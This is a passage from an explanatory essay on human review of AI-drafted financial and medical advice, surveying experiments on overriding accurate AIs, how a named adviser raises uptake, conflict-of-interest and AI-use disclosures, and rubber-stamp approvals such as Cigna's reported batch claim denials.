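Reviewers may also lose the skills they need over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983: as a machine does more, the operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is starting to happen with AI agents, though they describe some of the evidence as early. Three of the five tutors whom researchers interviewed, however, said they had learned something about teaching from the AI's drafts. But a reviewer who learns the job from the AI could also pick up its mistaken habits, and would then be less likely to notice them in a draft.

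### When the AI is right more often than the reviewer

In the dermatology study, the doctors wrongly overrode the AI 67 times and caught 31 of its errors. Wrong overrides are likely to outnumber caught errors more often as models improve, and this can happen even with the best-qualified reviewers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the literature and running code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

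Chandra and colleagues conclude that some leading models may already be better at concrete calculations than the best human researchers. An expert who overruled one of these models because their own answer differed could easily be wrong, despite seeming well qualified to judge. Two different answers can also both be acceptable, as the researchers found after the final runs with two problems whose wording left a choice of conventions open. Similarly, in financial planning, one projection may adjust a pension for inflation while another doesn't, and an adviser who sees two different totals may change a figure that wasn't wrong.

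Strong models' apparent mistakes on older physics tests have often turned out to be errors in the tests or their grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol repeatedly failed. On HLE-Physics, it attributed 86 of 98 apparent errors to the test itself, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. On PRISM-Physics, it attributed 26 to the test, 48 to the grading and none to the model. Questions the model repeatedly fails are the most likely to be flawed, so these proportions won't hold for every disagreement between a person and an AI.

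An adviser who overrides an AI whenever they disagree can create more errors than they fix. Suppose an AI and an adviser separately calculate the tax on a client's withdrawal, and the AI is right 98% of the time and the adviser 90%. Assume their errors are unrelated and they never produce the same wrong figure. Out of 1,000 clients, they disagree about 118. The AI is right in 98 of these cases, the adviser in 18, and neither in 2. An adviser who always used their own figure would fix 18 errors and create 98.

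The adviser's calculation is still useful because it shows which cases deserve extra time. The AI is wrong for only 2% of all clients but for 17% of those where the two figures differ. An adviser who rechecked both calculations in those cases, and changed the AI's figure only after finding its mistake, could catch most of its errors and introduce few new ones. The adviser would need the humility to assume at first that the mistake is probably their own.

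The recruiters and bankers thought they could judge individual cases and applicants' softer qualities better than the AI. Some may have been right, but on average their overrides cost them money. A reviewer can also feel that changing nothing means they haven't done their job.

The opposite problem arises when reviewers know that the subject is beyond them. Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026), in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, asked 12 staff at university disability offices to describe figures from computing research for people who can't see them. The staff wrote some descriptions alone and some with ChatGPT. Experts in the field rated the ones written with ChatGPT more highly, and the staff wrote them faster and with more confidence. But they did little to evaluate the AI's text. Leaving it unchanged was probably right on average,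 since the descriptions they wrote alone were worse. It also meant that if ChatGPT misread a graph, the mistake would probably reach a reader who couldn't see the graph.

A reviewer can still add something to the work of a very accurate AI if they have facts it lacks. Chandra and colleagues note that concrete calculations come late in scientific work, after someone has chosen the right question, and that the earlier stages still need human experts. An AI could likewise calculate the tax on a withdrawal correctly when the client shouldn't be making the withdrawal at all. An adviser will usually be wrong to change a tax figure because it looks too high, but probably right to change it because the client moved abroad in March.

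## How a human's name changes what clients do

Clients can see an adviser's name on a draft but not how carefully the adviser checked it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how much that name raises uptake of the advice. The study measured what bankers at a large German savings bank changed in an AI's advice and what customers did with the result.

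### What the bankers changed

The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. The network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans it hadn't seen. It turned each prediction into a risk rating, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and a recommendation to invest or not.

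In September 2021, 27 bankers assessed ten loans each. They gave each loan a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and could revise their own answers. The share of their recommendations that matched the AI's rose from about 59% before they saw its rating to 70% afterwards.

The bankers' final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could be due to chance, but 27 bankers are too few to rule out a real effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the bankers could have lowered accuracy by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 2.

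The bankers often overrode the AI's recommendations but did not make them more accurate. Each recommendation was a yes or a no, so every override either fixed an error or created one. If the bankers overrode the AI on 30 loans in every 100 and accuracy fell by 3 points, then 13 or 14 of the overrides fixed errors and 16 or 17 created them.

The bankers did this under favourable conditions. They judged each loan before seeing the AI's rating, which should have protected them from anchoring. They also earned €10 for each correct recommendation on two randomly drawn loans, and nothing for steering customers towards a particular loan. An adviser with forty drafts to approve and a commission to earn has none of these advantages. The bankers were at one disadvantage, because they saw only the seven facts the AI had used and couldn't draw on their own knowledge of the borrower.

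### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two of the bank's branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first alone and then with advice. A lottery would pay at least a tenth of the customers the proceeds of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice labelled as coming from an AI (45 customers), a banker working with an AI (42) or a banker (43). The last two groups got the same advice, but the researchers didn't tell the third group that the banker had used AI. For each loan, this was the advice bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating, although the researchers told customers that it came from a single banker.

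The bankers' advice and the AI's were each right on seven of the ten loans. The bankers reversed the AI's recommendation on two loans, fixing one mistake and making another. On a third loan, which later defaulted, they raised the AI's risk rating from low to high but still recommended investing.

On four loans, the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, so any difference in how customers responded should come from the label.

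| Label on the advice | Decisions that matched it before customers saw it | Decisions that matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69% | 68% |
| Banker working with AI | 66% | 79% |

The AI's advice made no net difference to these decisions, but the same advice with a banker's name on it raised the share of decisions that matched the advice by about 14 percentage points.

After adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that naming a banker increased the share of decisions across all ten loans that matched the advice by 15.5 percentage points. With so few customers, the true effect could plausibly be from about 6 to 25 points. The estimate was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 for safer ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about a banker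 and an AI.

Besides naming a person, the banker labels included a promise that the banker's commission gave them no reason to mislead anyone, and some of the effect may have come from that promise. The advice on all four loans in the table was correct, so the cleanest comparison can't show whether a banker's name also makes people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

The paper also reports that payoffs rose by about 45%, but this doesn't mean customers made 45% more money, because the researchers compared the logarithms of the payoffs. Logarithms give far more weight to a loan that defaults and pays nothing than to a missed gain. The named banker probably helped mainly by getting more customers to avoid loans that defaulted.

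The advice looks less helpful when measured in euros. Across all three groups, the average €100 decision was worth about €115 before the advice and €111 after it. One likely reason is that the AI and the bankers both advised against funding a five-year loan at 18.25% interest, which the borrower repaid. Anyone who lent €100 anyway would have ended up with €231.

### Why the banker's name mattered

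Customers might have followed the banker because they expected better advice. The researchers tested this online in 2024 with 100 German speakers and analysed results from 87. Everyone got identical advice on the same ten loans. The researchers told participants that their adviser, whether an AI or a banker using AI, was right about 70% of the time. They no longer promised anything about commission. Naming a banker still raised the share of decisions that matched the advice by 7.1 percentage points.

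Before they learned who their adviser was, participants guessed that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker using AI 76%. Adjusting for these guesses hardly changed the effect of the banker's name.

Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content people felt relying on the adviser, explained more. Participants who were unsure of their own decisions felt more of it when a banker was involved, and participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. Yang and colleagues estimate that this raised matching by about 4 points among the less certain participants and had no detectable effect among the more confident ones.

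This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The banker's involvement clearly raised emotional trust only among people who were unsure, not on average. Participants also reported their feelings after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice.

If comfort explains the effect, a banker's name will also make people follow bad advice, because the comfort doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their results where the AI is unreliable. Clients there may trust advice they would have been right to discount. HEC Paris' press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), is more upbeat and quotes Yang calling the human in the loop a possible "strategic advantage".

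The bank experiment is also old by AI standards. It took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and its AI gave a rating and a recommendation but no written reasons. People who now ask chatbots about their savings may need less reassurance from a banker. The smaller effect in 2024 is consistent with this, but the participants and labels also differed, and the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance.

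### What the extra uptake is worth

The matching rates of 68% and 79% can be used as uptake in the earlier formula for the value of advice to the client. If right advice gains the client 1, wrong advice loses them 1, and the cost of review is ignored, the value is uptake × (share of advice that is right − share that is wrong). For advice that has an AI label and is right 70% of the time, the value is 0.68 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.27.

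| Share of advice that is right | Value with an AI named | Value with a banker named |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 40% | −0.14 | −0.16 |

The banker's name increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice by about 16%. This effect is much smaller than in the earlier example, where an adviser's name doubled uptake from 30% to 60%.

A gain of this size would only just make up for a small loss of accuracy. If the bankers' changes had lowered accuracy from 70% to about 67%, customers would have been no better off than with the AI alone. The best estimate from the first stage is that individual bankers lowered accuracy by the same 3 points, although the advice customers received was as accurate as the AI's.

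These figures are only an illustration, because a decision can match the advice without being caused by it. Most of the matching customers had already reached the same decision alone. If uptake counted only the net change after customers saw the advice, it would be about zero for the AI and 14% for the banker. The AI's advice would then be worth about zero whether 70% or 40% of it was right, while the banker's would be worth about 0.05 at 70% and −0.03 at 40%. All of the benefit or harm would therefore come from the banker's name.

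### Do people notice unsound suggestions?

The calculation assumes that clients follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. An experiment in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) tested this by giving some people deliberately bad suggestions. Canadian adults divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, fixed income (such as bonds) and cash. A short questionnaire classed each person as a growth, balanced or conservative investor. Most then got a suggestion from a person named Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool named Kai.

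People followed the suggestion most closely when it came from Alex using AI. Their choices deviated from it by 8.9% less than those of people advised by Alex alone, and people advised by Kai fell in between. The difference wasn't statistically significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for multiple comparisons, and the Ontario Securities Commission cautions that it may be due to chance. The experiment only weakly supports the German result, even though it was far larger, with 4,834 people in the main analysis.

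The unsound suggestions broke widely accepted rules of investing, for example by telling a cautious investor to put 75% into equities. People deviated 74% less from the sound suggestions than from the unsound ones. But the sound suggestions were also closer to what people chose without any advice, so the smaller deviation may not reflect good judgement. The percentages in this table are the share of the money in equities.

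| Type of investor | Chosen without advice | Sound suggestion | Chosen after it | Unsound suggestion | Chosen after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

Unsound suggestions moved the share people put in equities by 6 to 10 percentage points, at least as much as sound ones, which moved it by 6 or 7. Conservative investors who got unsound suggestions put about $2,000 more of their $20,000 into equities than those who got no advice. The comparison between sound and unsound suggestions is slightly rough because the researchers collected the data on sound ones about three months before the rest.

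In an earlier round of the experiment, the unsound suggestions put 20% into cash, which the researchers considered far too much, but people followed them more closely than the sound ones. People wanted to hold about 20% in cash anyway, so they probably found it easier to accept advice that agreed with them.

A human's involvement didn't noticeably change how well people resisted unsound suggestions, but it may have affected how much they trusted them. People trusted unsound suggestions from Kai, or from Alex using AI, slightly less than sound ones from Alex. They trusted unsound suggestions from Alex alone about as much as his sound ones. The money was imaginary and nobody had a relationship with Alex, so the experiment may understate how closely people would follow their own adviser.

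### Evidence from medicine

Some recent medical studies support the German result. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) showed 879 Dutch adults results from a simulated phone app that assesses photos of moles. When participants were told that a dermatologist supervised the AI, their average trust rose from 65.7 to 76.9 out of 100, and the odds of intending to follow the advice more closely were 1.7 times as high. Each participant saw results both with and without the dermatologist, which may have drawn attention to the difference, and none was seeking advice about a real mole.

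In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Among 340 US patients, a statement that a healthcare provider had verified the results increased both trust in the app and willingness to use it. It increased the likelihood of trust roughly as much as information that the app was highly accurate, with both effects between 14% and 19%.

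Other studies found no such benefit. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions and varied only the stated author (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*). People rated answers attributed to a doctor and an AI together as no more reliable or empathetic than answers attributed to an AI alone, and rated both below answers attributed to a doctor. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether the advice was labeled as human or AI.

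One possible explanation is that people respond to the role the human appears to play. The German bank told customers that the banker always made the final decision. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, the label described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. But this can't be the full explanation, because the dermatologist in the Dutch study only supervised the AI and still raised trust.

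*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the role matters. It reports two experiments in which members of the German public imagined visiting an eye doctor. In the first, people trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features in an image (5.00 against 5.37 on a seven-point scale). In the second, this difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the images before looking at the AI's output. Neither experiment found a significant difference in willingness to follow the advice, so the effect on trust may not change what patients do.

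An adviser who approves a finished AI draft is more like the doctor who revises a chatbot's answer than a banker who assesses the loan first. If a firm called that adviser the decision-maker, clients might well follow the advice more often, but they could not easily tell whether the description was true.

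## What disclosure to the client achieves

If clients can't tell how carefully an adviser checked a draft, the obvious remedy is to tell them more. Regulators have long taken this approach to conflicts of interest, and in theory it works in two ways. A client who knows that the adviser earns more from one fund can trust the advice less or correct for its likely bias. An adviser who expects this also has a reason to avoid the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, accept that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and well informed.

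To discount biased advice correctly, a client has to know the direction and size of the bias. A client who knows that estate agents overstate house values by $20,000 can subtract that amount, but one who hears only that the agent "may have a conflict of interest" has to guess. Disclosure also must not change the advice. If the agent reacts to it by overstating the value by $40,000, a client who subtracts $20,000 is still misled by $20,000, the same as if there had been no disclosure.

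### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Students playing advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Students playing estimators received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results.

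Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers had the same pay scale, so they wanted the estimator to be accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Some of these advisers' suggestions had a note in bold type underneath, disclosing this incentive to the estimator. The table shows averages per jar.

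| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's income | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
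| Adviser's income | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the suggestions more, and the gap between the average suggestion and the average guess widened from $3.35 to $6.02. That extra $2.67 offset only part of the $4.00 increase, so the average guess still rose by $1.33. With disclosure, estimators earned 34 cents less per round than those who heard nothing about the conflict, and advisers earned 36 cents more.

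The increase in estimators' errors is statistically significant, but the differences in income narrowly miss the usual threshold. Most people underestimated the money in the jars, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate, and discounting that advice made them less so.

A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses near the university, avoided this problem because people judged house prices fairly well. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly more, which made their guesses more accurate. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that these estimators still earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

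### Why the advice gets worse

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is *moral licence*. Most advisers feel some duty to the client and exaggerate less than they could, but once they have given a warning, misleading the client feels fairer. The second is *strategic exaggeration*, in which advisers exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount their advice.

The evidence for moral licence is stronger. In a later experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants judged it less unethical to give misleading advice if a disclosure came first. In another experiment, many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group toned it down because they expected clients to ignore advice that was too obviously inflated. Strategic exaggeration also doesn't fully make sense for a purely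 selfish adviser, who should already have been exaggerating as much as was profitable.

### Why clients discount too little

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

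Clients also rarely know how much a commission changes advice. An honest adviser can be biased without realising it, like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves. But many people think of a conflict of interest as a choice between honesty and corruption, so a client who considers the adviser honest may see nothing to correct.

Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that disclosing a conflict could make a blogger seem more expert and more persuasive, though less so when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A client might similarly conclude that an adviser with links to a fund company must know its funds well.

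### Less trust, more pressure

Clients who do become suspicious may still follow the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger who had to choose between two lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers could enter a lottery themselves only if the other person chose B. Disclosing this conflict made people more likely to follow bad advice. Among those whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 81% chose it with disclosure, compared with 53% without.

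People who received the disclosure reported trusting the advice less, but also feeling more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Once both sides know what the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure can come across as a request for a favour. People may also worry that refusing will look like an accusation. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found this worry in four further experiments, including one in the field.

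The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. So a client who learns about a commission from the adviser in person should probably take the proposal home before signing it.

### When disclosure helps

The advisers in these experiments couldn't refuse the conflict of interest, but many real advisers can. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice. Each adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised someone who had to estimate the number after seeing only a small corner of the grid. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

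Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose pay that gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The average suggestion fell from 62 dots too high to 8 dots too high, and the share of people who estimated accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict and gave a reason cited ethics, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it. In a further experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, but the researchers made sure people noticed when an adviser chose to say nothing.

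Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) cites research on US states that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. Payments fell among doctors who received less than $100 but rose among those who received more. People may give up small conflicts of interest more easily than lucrative ones when both are disclosed.

Deck and Tracy's own experiment tested whether reputation keeps advisers honest. Investors used star ratings from earlier rounds to choose between two experts, then chose between two jars of coins. An expert earned 75 cents from each investor who chose them, plus 50 cents if the investor picked jar A. The experts showed no bias towards jar A without disclosure, but with it they valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. That difference is only marginally significant after accounting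 for each expert having made many estimates. If it is real, competition for clients had kept the experts honest and disclosure undid some of that benefit.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favourable to disclosure often make lying unrealistically easy to spot. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and clients later learned that the advice had fallen outside it. In another, clients who chose to punish bad advice could be certain the punishment would follow. Real advisers usually have a plausible excuse, and many are biased without intending to be. Cain helped run the experiments in which disclosure backfired, so this isn't a neutral review, but the argument fits financial advice well. An adviser can always blame a poor return on the market, and one who passes on an AI's error can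 also blame the software.

### Testing a mortgage form

In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them for arranging loans with higher interest rates. Lenders that dealt directly with borrowers wouldn't have to disclose what they earned from the same kind of loan. Lacko and Pappalardo tested this disclosure for the Federal Trade Commission in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004). They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans, using shortened versions of the proposed form and two alternatives.

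When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of people who saw no disclosure correctly identified it as cheaper. Among people who saw the disclosure, only 63–72% did, depending on the version, and 16–27% said they would choose the more expensive loan. When the two loans cost the same, at least 95% of people who saw no disclosure recognised this, compared with 49–57% of those who saw one. Most of those who wrongly saw a difference thought the broker's loan cost more.

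The borrowers seem to have treated the broker's payment as an extra cost, although the form already showed the full cost of each loan. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because many borrowers wouldn't read the disclosure. Lacko and Pappalardo recommend making the cost of the loan clearer instead. A rule that made advisers disclose an AI's error rate but not their own could similarly bias clients against AI-assisted advice, even where it was more accurate.

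### Three things to disclose about AI

A firm that uses AI could tell the client at least three different things:

| Disclosure | Example | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI was used | "We used AI to prepare this proposal." | Almost nothing about whether the proposal is right |
| How accurate the AI is | "About 10% of its drafts contain a serious error." | The risk before anyone checks the draft |
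| What the human checked | "I checked the fund charges but not the tax figures." | Which errors may still be there |

A client who knows about an adviser's commission can at least tell which products to be suspicious of. Learning that the adviser used AI doesn't help in this way, because the AI's errors may favour any product. Most of the recent experiments nevertheless test only the disclosure that AI was used.

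### What happens when people admit using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined how disclosing AI use affects trust across many kinds of work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in all 13 of the study's experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output didn't eliminate the drop in trust.

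Doctors face a similar reaction. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 1,030 US adults saw advertisements for family doctors who said they either used AI or never used it. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, were less willing to follow their treatment plans, and were more likely to want a second opinion. Some of the difference may reflect approval of the promise never to use AI. But *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) also found a penalty when the comparison advertisement didn't mention AI.

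That earlier experiment also suggests that people don't lower their trust according to risk. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.62 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis. It fell almost as far, to 3.66, when the doctor used AI only for administration, even though an AI that schedules appointments can't misdiagnose anyone. One explanation, from *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, is that people see AI use as illegitimate because it departs from the norm that humans do such work. If so, the loss of trust reflects disapproval more than an estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

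Disclosure can affect opinions of a text, whatever its quality. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 people, mostly patients of one US health system, to rate replies to medical messages. Respondents were more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human-written ones, by 0.30 points out of five. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI as the author than when it named a human, regardless of who wrote the reply. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied.

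Other results are more favourable. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers speculated about whether AI had written research abstracts that carried no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment with 40 news readers, detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures didn't, and both led readers to check sources more. If clients reacted the same way, even an uninformative disclosure could protect them a little by prompting them to look for errors.

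The penalty for admitting AI use is compatible with the finding that a banker's name raises uptake. The banker's name makes AI advice more attractive by adding a human, whereas an adviser whose clients assume that a person wrote everything can make the advice less attractive by disclosing that AI was used. The penalty isn't universal, since the German bank's customers followed the banker about as often whether or not they knew that an AI was involved.

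### The reason to say nothing

An adviser who expects clients to trust them less for using AI has a reason to hide it. But Ober reports that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the AI use. The University of Arizona describes this as a choice between a likely backlash now and a worse one later. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. A client who receives a finished proposal has little chance of finding out how the adviser produced it.

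In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents described situations in which people would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. One respondent worried about stigma despite being proud of the work.

Voluntary disclosure is likely to leave many clients uninformed, because they may not notice when an adviser says nothing about AI. If clients assumed that any adviser who didn't mention AI was using it, advisers who didn't use it would say so, and clients could infer that the rest did. This requires clients to notice the silence, as they did in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment. But patients in the study by Cavalier and colleagues rated messages with no label about the same as messages with a human label, which suggests that they assumed a human author unless told otherwise.

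Advisers may also describe their use of AI in flattering terms. In a survey of 524 US adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* found that 27% most trusted a diagnosis made by a doctor who then consulted AI, while 8% most trusted one made by AI and then checked by a doctor. A professional who reviews AI drafts therefore has a reason to describe the work as their own, with some help from AI.

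### "Reviewed by a professional"

When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five ways of disclosing AI use, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording would be misleading if the software wrote the message and the doctor approved it after a glance. Newsrooms face the same temptation to overstate the human role. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* reports that audiences are most comfortable when humans review AI content, but that comfort doesn't depend on the quality of the review.

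Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of its drafts, and two advisers review them. Each adviser introduces errors into 1% of the correct drafts, but one catches 10% of the AI's errors and the other catches 80%. As a result, 9.9% of the first adviser's clients get wrong advice, compared with 2.9% of the second's. In the earlier example, where wrong advice cost $10,000 and right advice gained $1,000, advice was worth following only if less than 9.1% of it was wrong. By that standard, clients should follow the second adviser's advice and ignore the first's, even though both advisers can truthfully say that a professional reviewed it.

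A measured catch rate would be much more informative, but to decide whether to follow the advice, the client also needs to know how often the final version is wrong and how serious the errors are. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and an adviser catches 80% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct drafts. Then 4.8% of clients still get wrong advice. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, an adviser who catches just 30% of its errors, with the same rate of wrong overrides, gives wrong advice to 2.4% of clients. The catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides help the client decide whether the adviser's checking is worth paying for.

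Averages don't show whether a particular proposal is wrong, so a client can't use them to correct a recommendation to sell nine funds. The client can refuse it, invest less or get part of it checked. They could decide better if they knew what the adviser compared with the original documents, what the adviser left unchecked, and which facts about the client the AI had. For example, a client who reads that the draft assumes no large withdrawals for five years can point out that they are buying a house in eight months.

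A firm that reports its errors may also lose trust, even if someone corrected them. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan and combined the results with earlier data on academic advising. People thought less of an expert who made a mistake, even when an AI helped correct it and the scan ended successfully. In this study the AI checked the human, so the result may not apply to advisers who check AI. If it does, a firm that reports its corrected errors could look worse than one that never measured its errors.

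### What remains untested

None of these experiments tested whether clients follow good advice more often than bad when they are given a measured catch rate. There is some evidence on simpler accuracy figures. In the smartwatch study, telling people that an app was highly accurate raised their trust. But in the German researchers' online experiment, people followed a banker more than an AI even though they had read that each was right about 70% of the time. Clients may therefore give extra weight to a professional's name even when they have the figures.

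The experiments on AI disclosure also mostly measured ratings and intentions, often in response to invented advertisements or messages. They can't show whether a client who has worked with an adviser for ten years would leave after learning about the AI. The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal, although in the 2026 study of doctors it was larger among people under 45.

The effect on the adviser's own checking is just as uncertain. Telling a client that AI drafted a proposal might give the adviser moral licence to check it less, since the client "has been warned". Requiring advisers to state what they checked might have the opposite effect. They could avoid an embarrassing answer by doing the checks, much as advisers in *Nothing to Declare* avoided having a conflict to disclose, but they could also tick a box without doing them.

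## When approval is a formality, and who then answers for the error

An adviser who ticks a box without checking the draft does not make it more accurate, but the tick still records who approved it. If the advice is wrong, that record may help decide who pays. Cases from health insurance, consulting and the courts show how much the outcome can vary.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for care because it wasn't medically necessary, one of its doctors usually has to make that judgement. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing such refusals in batches. Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, describes a system called PxDx that compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's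 list of accepted combinations, the system sent the claim to a doctor to reject. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds. According to company records the reporters obtained, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 70 doctors full time for the two months.

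Naito (2026) expresses this constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. When V × L stays above C, reviewers must skip some outputs or skim them all, and approval becomes a formality. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

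Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx matched codes, without AI, to speed up payment for routine tests, and that nobody was denied care, since patients had already had the treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one lawsuit go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling didn't confirm the 1.2-second figure, which comes from journalists who saw internal records.

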